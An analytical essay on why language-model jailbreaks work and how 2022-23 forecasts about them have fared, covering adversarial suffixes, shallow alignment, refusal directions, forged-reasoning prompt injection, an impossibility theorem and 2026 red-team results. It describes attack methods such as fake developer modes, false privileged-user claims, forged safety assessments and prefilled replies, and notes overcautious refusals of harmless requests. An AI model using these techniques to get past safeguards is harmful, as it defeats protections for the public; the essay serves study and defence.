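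This transfer is good evidence for the robustness account. The patch account allows for such attacks, since a string of gibberish is probably unlike anything in the refusal training, but it gives no reason to expect that a string found on one company's model will work on another's. It is less clear how much the transfer shows about networks in general. Zou and colleagues developed their strings largely on Vicuna, which its makers trained on ChatGPT's output, and they suggested this might be why OpenAI's models were easier to attack. Some of the transfer may therefore come from similarities between the models, which would fit the 2.1% success rate on Claude 2 but not the 66% on PaLM-2.

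A smaller result shows that the gibberish sometimes contributed little. For requests that still failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording the readable part of each, and got answers to nearly all of them.

### Where refusals sit in a model

Zou and colleagues' program targeted only the first words of the reply. Once the model had started to agree, it tended to supply the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this happens because safety training mostly changes how a reply begins.

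Researchers compared small Llama-2 and Gemma models before and after safety training. When they sent 330 harmful requests to the safety-trained Llama-2 model, 96.1% of its replies opened with one of two stock phrases. They then tested the base versions, which had no safety training, and began each reply with a stock refusal for the model to continue. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2, and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had already learned from ordinary writing that a person who starts by declining usually doesn't go on to help. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by making those few opening words more likely.

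To see whether it had taken that shortcut, they measured how far the two versions of a model differ at each point in a harmful answer:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{trained}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before token $k$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when both versions give the same probabilities for the next token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Accordingly, the trained models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as the researchers supplied more of the start of a harmful answer.

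The usual training does little to teach a model anything deeper than opening with a refusal. The sample refusals that people write refuse from the start, so they don't show a model how to stop once it has begun to help. During reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so it gets hardly any practice at recovering from one.

Qi and colleagues also retrained the Llama-2 chat model on 100 harmful examples. After six small updates, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. Six updates seem too few to teach the model all the knowledge those answers needed, so it much more likely had that knowledge already, which fits the patch account.

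*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* tests that account more directly. In it, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. As a model processes a token, it holds a long list of numbers called activations, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

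$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t\in H} x(t) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{t\in N} x(t)$$

In this formula, $x(t)$ is the activation for request $t$, $H$ is the set of harmful requests and $N$ is the set of harmless ones. The result, $r$, points from the typical harmless request towards the typical harmful one. The researchers calculated $r$ at many places in each model and kept the version that controlled refusals best.

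Adding $r$ to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. One model, asked for three benefits of yoga, replied that it could not provide them because yoga might be dangerous. Erasing $r$ mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and they otherwise worked almost as before. With $r$ erased, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 scored 79.8% instead of 79.9% on a broad test of knowledge, and 90.8% instead of 91.2% on school mathematics. Scores dropped consistently only on a test of truthfulness, perhaps because many of its questions are about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where a model that refuses behaves differently.

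This edit could not have brought back the underlying abilities if training had removed them, so the result is strong, direct evidence for that half of the patch account. However, erasing the direction did not disable every safeguard. On a separate set of requests, the edited 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 answered 62.9% with no standing instructions, but only 4.4% when the researchers restored Meta's default instructions, which include safety guidelines. Qwen's largest model, whose default instructions are minimal, answered 78% with them and 79% without.

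Arditi and colleagues also studied how a string of gibberish affects the inner workings of a small Qwen model. The string greatly weakened the refusal direction, and the parts of the network that normally attend to the harmful words attended to the gibberish instead. Here the patch and robustness accounts describe the same event, a search for an input that fails to trigger the patch. But the researchers tested only one string on one model.

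### One direction or several?

No later study seems to contradict the claim that models keep the ability to give harmful answers after refusal training. There is less support for the claim that the training's effect is narrow. Yudkowsky imagined small patches in various places, but Arditi and colleagues found a shared mechanism that affects refusals on all sorts of subjects. The gaps reported in *Jailbroken* suggest that only some kinds of request activate it, so refusal may be narrow in what sets it off rather than in how it works.

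Refusal now appears to involve more than the single direction described in 2024. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those where a model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were closer to each other than to the rest. Pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too much, apparently because they share a core, but erasing one left other components of refusal in place. Wollschläger and colleagues had already found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages that reviews this research. A single edit may therefore remove less of a model's refusal than the 2024 results suggested, but none of these findings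 implies that training deletes what a model knows.

Shallowness is also not a fixed property of refusals. If it results from how developers usually train models, they can presumably reduce it by changing the training. Qi and colleagues trained models on replies that begin with harmful content and then turn into refusals, which often made the models more resistant to several common attacks. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow alignment as the normal condition of language models, but describes a training method that has a model assess a request before a decision point that governs its answer. The changes from this training were spread over the whole assessment and peaked near the decision, instead of being concentrated in the first few tokens.

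### Does the model notice what it is being asked?

The comprehension account predicts that a jailbroken model does not recognize the request as harmful. *Minionese* describes contrary evidence from Zhao and colleagues, who in 2025 distinguished a direction that tracks whether a request is harmful from one that tracks whether the model will refuse it. Under some jailbreaks, the refusal signal disappeared while the harmfulness signal remained. If this holds widely, jailbroken models answer requests they have correctly classified as harmful.

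A harmfulness signal is evidence against the strong version of the comprehension account, in which a disguise works because the model mistakes the request for an innocent one. But it doesn't prove that the model understands the request, because a crude detector of alarming words would also produce such a signal. Arditi and colleagues accepted that the direction they found might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing that has a simple name.

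Later research has supported a weaker version of this explanation, that models rely on form where people would rely on meaning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) studies how models track who is speaking. A chatbot receives everything as one stream of text, so developers insert labels to mark which parts come from the user, a web page or the model's own reasoning. The labels matter because some speakers deserve more trust than others. For instance, a model should generally act on its own conclusions, but not on a stranger's claim about what those conclusions are.

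The researchers took harmful requests and added arguments for complying, written in the style of a model's private reasoning. Across six OpenAI models that had resisted standard jailbreaks 96% to 100% of the time, this worked on 60% of requests on average. Success on the GPT-5 family, released in 2025, ranged from 17% to 52%. An absurd justification, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as often as a plausible one (60% against 63%). When another model reworded the same arguments in a different style, success fell from 61% to 10%.

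Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify, from a model's activations, whose text the model was processing. They trained it on identical passages under different labels, so that it could learn only the effect of the labels. They then tested it on a conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning registered as reasoning with a probability of 85% when it was correctly labelled, 83% when the labels were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's words. Across 626 attacks, those that registered least strongly as the model's own reasoning succeeded 9% of the time, and those that registered most strongly succeeded 90% of the time.

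This is the best evidence for anything like the ethics critics' view. The models went by how the text sounded and ignored both the label and the sense of the argument. Ye and colleagues also concluded that current defences work by memorising known attacks, which is almost the patch account. The cue that misled the models was one that attackers control, which is the robustness researchers' point. But the study covers only attacks that imitate a more trusted speaker. Someone who asks for forbidden facts in a poem isn't imitating anyone, so role confusion can't explain everything that happened on ChatGPT's first day. The classifier results also come from four open models of moderate size.

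### A theorem about what training cannot guarantee

In April 2023 Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), tried to prove that the problem is unavoidable. Suppose a function $B$ scores every sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. They write the model's distribution over text, $P$, as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved one:

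$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ is how much of the bad part remains after training. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- $\alpha$ is greater than zero, however small;
- text from the bad part scores no higher than some negative number $\gamma$ on average;
- the two parts stay distinguishable, so that however much text the bad part has already written, its next sentence still differs from what the good part would write by more than a fixed amount $\beta$ on average, as measured by $D_{\text{KL}}$.

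Then for any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a prompt $s^*$ after which the model's average score is below $\gamma+\epsilon$. This means that if training leaves any trace of the bad behaviour, some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly as its worst part.

The reason is a form of Bayes' rule. After a prompt $s$, the relative weight of the two parts becomes

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

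A prompt that reads like the bad part's writing makes the second fraction large. Take $\beta = 1$ and suppose that each sentence of such a prompt multiplies the ratio by $e$, or about 2.7. If training has reduced $\alpha$ to one in a million, about 14 sentences bring the two parts level and 19 give the bad part 99% of the weight. Reducing $\alpha$ by another factor of a thousand costs the attacker only about seven more sentences. (These figures are invented, and real sentences would not all contribute equally.)

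Wolf and colleagues extend the result, under some further assumptions, to models given protective instructions and to attacks spread over a conversation. They also show that picking the best of several replies does not guarantee good behaviour. They regard the ChatGPT jailbreaks as a large-scale demonstration of the theorem. In their tests on LLaMA models, prompts built by their method brought out bad behaviour.

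But the theorem proves less than its title suggests. It shows that a bad prompt exists, not that an attacker can find it quickly or that a person would ever type something like it. It covers only the model, so it does not rule out a separate filter that blocks the prompt or the reply. A low score on $B$ does not mean that an answer is correct or useful to a criminal. The theorem also would not apply if training removed the behaviour completely, because $\alpha$ would then be zero.

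The proof depends mostly on the assumption about distinguishability. It treats bad text in the prompt as evidence that the bad part is writing. In a chatbot, though, the user writes the prompt. A model that kept firm track of this could treat an abusive message as evidence about the user and remain just as polite. In the theorem's terms, both parts would assign about the same probability to the user's words, and the ratio would hardly change. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that the models they tested don't keep track of who wrote the prompt well enough to avoid the problem this way, but this failure isn't mathematically necessary.

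The theorem also can't show which explanation is right, because it is consistent with both. A small $\alpha$ can describe an ability that a patch has hidden but not removed, and under the robustness account, an $s^*$ exists for every network.

### How far the explanations can be separated

The most specific correct prediction came from the robustness account. Carlini and colleagues named the kind of attack and the kind of model in advance, when the existing programs had just failed, and the attack appeared within weeks. The prediction was somewhat less bold than it looks, because they presented it as a conjecture they could not prove, Wallace and colleagues had already done something similar to GPT-2, and Carlini and Nasr, who co-authored both 2023 papers, might have had some idea of what was coming. Even so, anyone who took Vicuna's 8% at face value would have predicted the opposite.

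Yudkowsky's guess came earlier and is more specific about what happens inside a model. He proposed no experiment and thought nobody would be able to check it, but Arditi and colleagues came close to checking it within two years, and their result favoured his guess. His account also explains why a jailbroken chatbot gives a competent answer instead of nonsense, which the robustness account does not. *Jailbroken* likewise distinguishes attacks that cause a mistake from attacks that bring out an ability the model already has.

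The patch and robustness accounts are compatible, and they lead to the same expectations for most actual jailbreaks. The patch account describes what refusal training leaves behind, and the robustness account describes how easily an attacker can reach it. Their implications would differ for a model that had never learned the dangerous material, perhaps because its developers had kept it out of the training data. The patch account implies that such a model has nothing to uncover. The robustness account implies that an attacker could still force it to write almost any words he chose, as Carlini and colleagues did using pictures, but he would already have to know the words.

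## How have the forecasts made after the first jailbreaks fared?

None of the works graded so far gives a date by which jailbreaks would stop or states outright that they would continue for years, so no group scored higher than *implied* on the claim that patches and larger models will not end the problem. People made more specific forecasts after they saw ChatGPT fail. At least five were made between December 2022 and March 2023, too late to count as foresight but early enough to check against nearly four years of evidence.

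Jailbreaks still work in late 2026, so forecasts of a solution have not yet come true. Scott Alexander guessed that jailbreaking would become hard for most people but not impossible. His forecast has been the closest, at least for the best-protected chatbots.

### Five forecasts

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the bleakest forecast within days of ChatGPT's release. He collected the first attacks in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* and thought they showed "the full futility of this type of approach". He was referring to "output tuning", or training a system to withhold answers it can give. He expected people to find a way to use any ability the system still had.

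Two more forecasts come from the online discussion in December 2022 in which Yudkowsky suggested that refusals are small patches. One participant expected that developers would find it easier to make a model robust to jailbreaks, "enough so for practical purposes", than to stop it making things up. He explained that models learn to invent facts in their first stage of training, and that raters who misjudge an answer can reinforce this. He thought jailbreaks would need less data to fix, but still called the problem challenging because developers would have to generate strong attacks to train against. He hoped that once jailbreaking was "mostly fixed", nobody would conclude that much smarter models would be as easy to align.

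This was apparently Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI. Another participant calls him Jacob, and he takes his figures from WebGPT, which Hilton helped build.

The other participant was apparently Paul Christiano, who refers to an early version of RLHF as "our original method". He wrote that stopping a model from discussing particular topics was a difficult problem but "I expect it to be solved", without giving a date. He thought the work was hard because the training data has to include attacks, which are expensive to produce. He also guessed that OpenAI had more urgent priorities, since GPT-3 was kept from earning money mainly by not being smart enough. He thought it might even be best if the problem resisted simple fixes, because researchers would then have to develop better methods, which might also work on an AI that was deliberately deceiving its makers.

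Alexander predicted on Astral Codex Ten that month, with regret, that OpenAI would "probably solve its immediate PR problem". He assumed the company had released ChatGPT partly to get free labour from the public, who had found thousands of prompts that made it misbehave, and that it was now training those failures away one by one. He thought it might never finish, but that within "a few months or years" its chatbots might be about as secure as most other software, which only "Mossad and a few obsessives" can defeat (Mossad is Israel's foreign intelligence service), while ordinary people use the product as intended. He thought this might be good enough for GPT-4 and the next few products, but that the approach would fail with any AI for which a single failure would be disastrous.

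Only one of the five forecasts includes probabilities. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, published on 5 March 2023, FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did), a 45% chance that it would happen afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never would. FAR.AI deliberately set a low bar, counting the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. A system would pass even if attackers could permanently trick it into giving them 10% more in a trade. It would also pass if they could divert most of its resources for a while, provided that the damage was not lasting and they eventually ran out of tricks.

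### What refusal training does by itself

The forecasts by Mowshowitz, Hilton, Christiano and Alexander were mainly about training, because that was OpenAI's main defence at the time. The best recent evidence about training by itself comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' parameters. Anyone can run these models on their own computers without the filters DeepSeek might add to its own service, so training is the only protection that reliably comes with them.

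In early 2025, researchers from the networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania sent 50 common jailbreak prompts to the model DeepSeek R1. Fortune (2025) reported that R1 blocked none of them, while other leading models resisted at least partially.

The company's later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, looked much safer on ordinary tests but was about as easy to break. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, describe how FAR.AI tested it on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. FAR.AI then tried three kinds of attack, all through DeepSeek's own online service.

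| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker has to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulated test mode for developers, with no restrictions | 100% | 15 minutes | The user's message |
| A false claim to be a privileged user | 99.6% | 45 minutes | The message and the standing instructions |
| A forged safety assessment that approves the request | 99.6% | 150 minutes | Both of these, and the start of the model's reply |

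The first attack closely resembles the invented "modes" that users announced to ChatGPT on its first day, three and a half years earlier. Someone had already posted it on social media to break an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked for FAR.AI on the new one unchanged. The third exploits the weakness that Qi and colleagues described in 2024, that a model tends to keep complying once it has begun. It requires writing the start of the model's reply, which ordinary users of a chatbot website usually cannot do but programmers using DeepSeek's service can.

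DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also nearly as competent at biology, chemistry and coding when jailbroken as it was otherwise. Struppek and colleagues point out that the company cannot patch copies of the model that people have already downloaded, so a working attack on those copies works for good. (Any filter that DeepSeek ran on its online service evidently did not stop the attacks either.)

DeepSeek's models alone are limited evidence about refusal training, and the company may have put less effort into it than others. MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, ran a broader test that compared the safety of 39 models in normal use and under jailbreak attack, sometimes using pictures as well as text. All 39 scored worse under attack, though that would include any model whose score fell only slightly. Still, after years of patching, one might have expected at least one exception.

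### What the added layers do

Several companies now put other defences around a trained model. These include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous-looking inputs and outputs, and monitors that check the model's reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had a simple defence of this kind in 2022, its Moderation API.

In July 2026 FAR.AI measured how well four leading models resisted attack with all such defences in place. Its staff broke publicly documented jailbreaks down into more than 60 techniques and built a program to recombine them (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on each model, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and computer attacks. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters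 of the harmful requests in one of these areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

If each attack counts once, 77% of the expert-guided attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks. For the two strongest models, we can ask what success rate is still compatible with 500 failures in a row. If each expert-guided attack had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the highest plausible value (at the usual 95% confidence level) solves

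$$(1-p)^{500} = 0.05$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.6%. So the gap between the strongest and weakest models is very unlikely to be luck. But the calculation covers only attacks drawn from the same toolkit in the same way, and an attacker with a new idea is outside it.

There are other reasons not to read the two zeros as a solution. According to the press release's subtitle, the two models "did not fail once", but an attack that got answers to half of the biology requests would not have counted as a failure. The $14,200 is the lowest price consistent with a search that found nothing, so the true cost could be far higher, or much lower for someone with a different method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that its headline figures are for a low-effort attacker and that FAR.AI deliberately left out some attacks. FAR.AI also tests unreleased models for many developers, which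 gives it expertise but means it is not fully independent of the companies it ranks.

It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from the added layers. FAR.AI attributes the best results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. But it did not repeat the attacks with the classifiers switched off, so it cannot rule out that Anthropic and OpenAI also trained their models to refuse more reliably than their rivals did. Its explanation is still probably right, because publicly known tricks got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training almost every time, and Xu and colleagues found in 2020 that a separate filter protected a chatbot considerably better than training alone.

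A second set of measurements, from December, is less encouraging. Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, publishes a Frontier Hazard Tracker that draws on the experience of more than 23,000 people who attack models in its contests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. A patient attacker may therefore succeed where FAR.AI's program did not.

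The tracker also covers prompt injection, in which attackers plant instructions in what a model reads. These attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% of the time against an open model from the chipmaker Nvidia. Google had been one of the two weak performers in July, so a company's rank on one test is a poor guide to its rank on the next. Google may have improved its newer model, or the two kinds of attack may call for different defences.

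### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that did best in FAR.AI's ranking, had gone offline over a reported jailbreak seven weeks before the ranking came out. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and a related model, Claude Mythos 5. The order was an export control directive, which restricts what foreigners may obtain from American companies. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the government's use of export controls on AI.

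CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government thought it had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards.

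The bypass was very simple. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that Amazon had found it could get Fable 5 to look for security holes in a program by presenting the task as repairing the code. Anthropic considered this minor because less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same holes. Techzine agreed but admitted that it knew little about the specifics. It also repeated a claim that the US National Security Agency had used Mythos to break into classified systems within hours, which makes the alarm easier to understand even if the bypass did not justify it.

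Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, went further. "That is not a guardrail bypass", she wrote, in a passage that Willison quoted on 16 June. People who defend software need an AI to find a fault, repair it and check the repair, and she thought the prompts had succeeded because they asked for exactly this. Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

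Whether this was a jailbreak depends on what Anthropic meant the model to refuse, and the company's later account of its policy suggests that this is partly a matter of degree. Anthropic divides computer security requests into four categories. Its classifiers should block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and for now also "high-risk dual use", which covers legitimate professional work that an attacker could just as easily be doing. They should allow plainly defensive work, such as repairing known faults. A "low-risk" category falls between these and includes finding faults that other models can already find. Anthropic has no strong objection to these requests but blocks a large share of them as a safety margin.

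By that account, the bypass got past a refusal and obtained something Anthropic did not much mind giving away. This supports the claim that plain language can get past a safeguard, but it is poor evidence that anyone could get dangerous help from Fable 5. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that a model can't distinguish a harmful purpose from an innocent one when the request is the same. Their argument fits the episode better than most theories of jailbreaking do.

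Fable 5 returned after about three weeks, with a wider safety margin than Anthropic had used for earlier models. Because attackers are rare, such a margin mostly blocks innocent requests. In a hypothetical example, if one security request in 1,000 came from an attacker and a classifier wrongly blocked 2% of the others, it would block about 20 innocent requests for every attacker's request it could stop. Someone in the December 2022 discussion had given a similar warning that a chatbot which avoided every dangerous subject would be useless to chemistry students, crime novelists and the police. Part of the robustness that FAR.AI measured in July probably came from blocking requests that Anthropic would have preferred to answer.

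The episode also affected other companies. Techzine reported that OpenAI, apparently unnerved, decided to release its GPT-5.6 models in stages.

### Rating jailbreaks by severity

The confusion in June arose partly because there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Researchers who report jailbreaks face the same problem. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave and his co-authors complain that AI companies listen to FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, but dispute how serious its findings are and decide for themselves when to act on them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a definite route for reporting jailbreaks.

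Anthropic proposed a scale when it brought Fable 5 back. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published a similar one in November 2026. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes the aim as a common method for measuring how severe an attempt to get round a model's cybersecurity safeguards is. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* sets out how the Forum's version works. Each jailbreak gets four scores from zero to three:

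- capability gain, or how much it gives an attacker beyond what other tools already offer;
- capability scope, or how many unrelated kinds of attack it works for;
- ease of deployment, or how little skill and effort someone needs to use it;
- ease of discovery, which runs from attacks that take a great deal of money or special access to find up to those that anyone can look up.

The first two measure severity and the others measure likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain carries the most weight. The scheme doesn't cover a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools, however easily it works.

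The June 2026 bypass would probably have rated zero for capability gain on either scale, if Kimi K2.7 could really find the same faults. That rating seems sensible, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in it. Anthropic drafted its scale just after losing nearly three weeks of business because of the bypass. The Forum's scale closely resembles Anthropic's, and Tom's Hardware could not confirm whether Anthropic had helped write it.

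These scales emphasize capability gain, so they are unsuitable for deciding whether jailbreaks are becoming less of a problem. Anthropic illustrates its version with a hypothetical jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before any tool could find the flaw, this jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak scores zero, although the model behaves the same way in both cases. Ratings could therefore fall over the years because other AI systems had gained the same abilities, without any improvement in refusals.

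The Forum's scheme is a draft, open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. It resembles CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. An industry that adopts a similar system for jailbreaks presumably expects to keep finding new ones.

### Scoring the forecasts

Alexander's forecast fits the company he was writing about quite well. In July 2026, three and a half years after he made it, an automated search using known techniques could not find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the areas where misuse would be most dangerous. The forecast also fits Claude Fable 5, but it was badly wrong about Grok 4.5, which cost $58 to break, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which took 15 minutes. Even for the strongest models, "Mossad" is an exaggeration on present evidence, because many hobbyists and nearly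 all criminal groups could afford $14,200. Anyone stopped by OpenAI's safeguards can also try a less well-defended model.

He was less accurate about how this would happen. He expected OpenAI to train its chatbot on thousands of failures found by users until few remained. Such training may have helped, but FAR.AI credits layers of defence, some of which operate outside the model. His warning about systems for which one failure would be disastrous remains untested. It is still relevant, because a test that counts an attack only when it works on three-quarters of requests is a poor measure of the risk of a single answer about a biological weapon.

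Mowshowitz was right about output tuning in the narrow sense. Later work has found no sign that refusal training removes an ability, and the attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered nearly all of the model's ability. "Full futility" was too strong if it covers all of a company's defences, because raising the price of an attack at least 240-fold, from $58 to over $14,200, is useful even if a way through exists. His prediction that people will find a way is also very hard to refute, because a better search might succeed where a long one failed.

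Hilton compared jailbreaks with made-up answers, and both problems remain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that made-up answers persist because most of the tests that developers use reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. It proposes changing how the whole field marks its tests, which suggests that no company can easily fix the problem alone. Meanwhile, two companies have achieved something like practical robustness to known jailbreaks in a few dangerous subjects, which is slight evidence for Hilton's forecast. But nobody has measured the two problems on a common scale. Hilton also expected the progress to come from training on strong attacks. If a chatbot is robust mainly because a second system checks its answers, he was right about the result but partly wrong about how it would be achieved.

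Christiano's expectation hasn't yet come true, but it can't be proved wrong because he set no deadline. His best case has partly happened, in that simple attempts to solve the problem failed and companies turned to more elaborate ones. However, he hoped for methods that would carry over to an AI working against its makers, and a classifier that looks for questions about weapons seems unlikely to do that.

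FAR.AI's probabilities are also unresolved, and they may stay that way. One common measure of such a forecast is the Brier score,

$$\sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given to outcome $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 for the outcome that occurs and 0 for the others. Lower is better. FAR.AI will score 0.965 if someone solves robustness before transformative AI, 0.465 if it happens afterwards and 0.665 if it never happens. A forecaster who gave each outcome a third would score 0.667 in every case. FAR.AI therefore does noticeably better than ignorance only if the middle outcome occurs, and nobody will ever be able to announce that "never" has come true.

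The essay's supporting claims are easier to check. In 2023 FAR.AI wrote that it knew of no machine-learning system doing anything non-trivial that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Its own tests in 2026 do not refute this, because they imitated attackers with few resources. FAR.AI also wrote that most attackers cannot find the serious flaws in ordinary software, whereas exploiting an AI system was "often alarmingly easy". That contrast has weakened for the best-protected models, and FAR.AI's tone has changed accordingly. When it launched its ranking, it wrote that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology". This claim is plausible for the attacks it tested, which are all known and have known defences. The 20% depends on whether the claim would also hold against an opponent with real resources.
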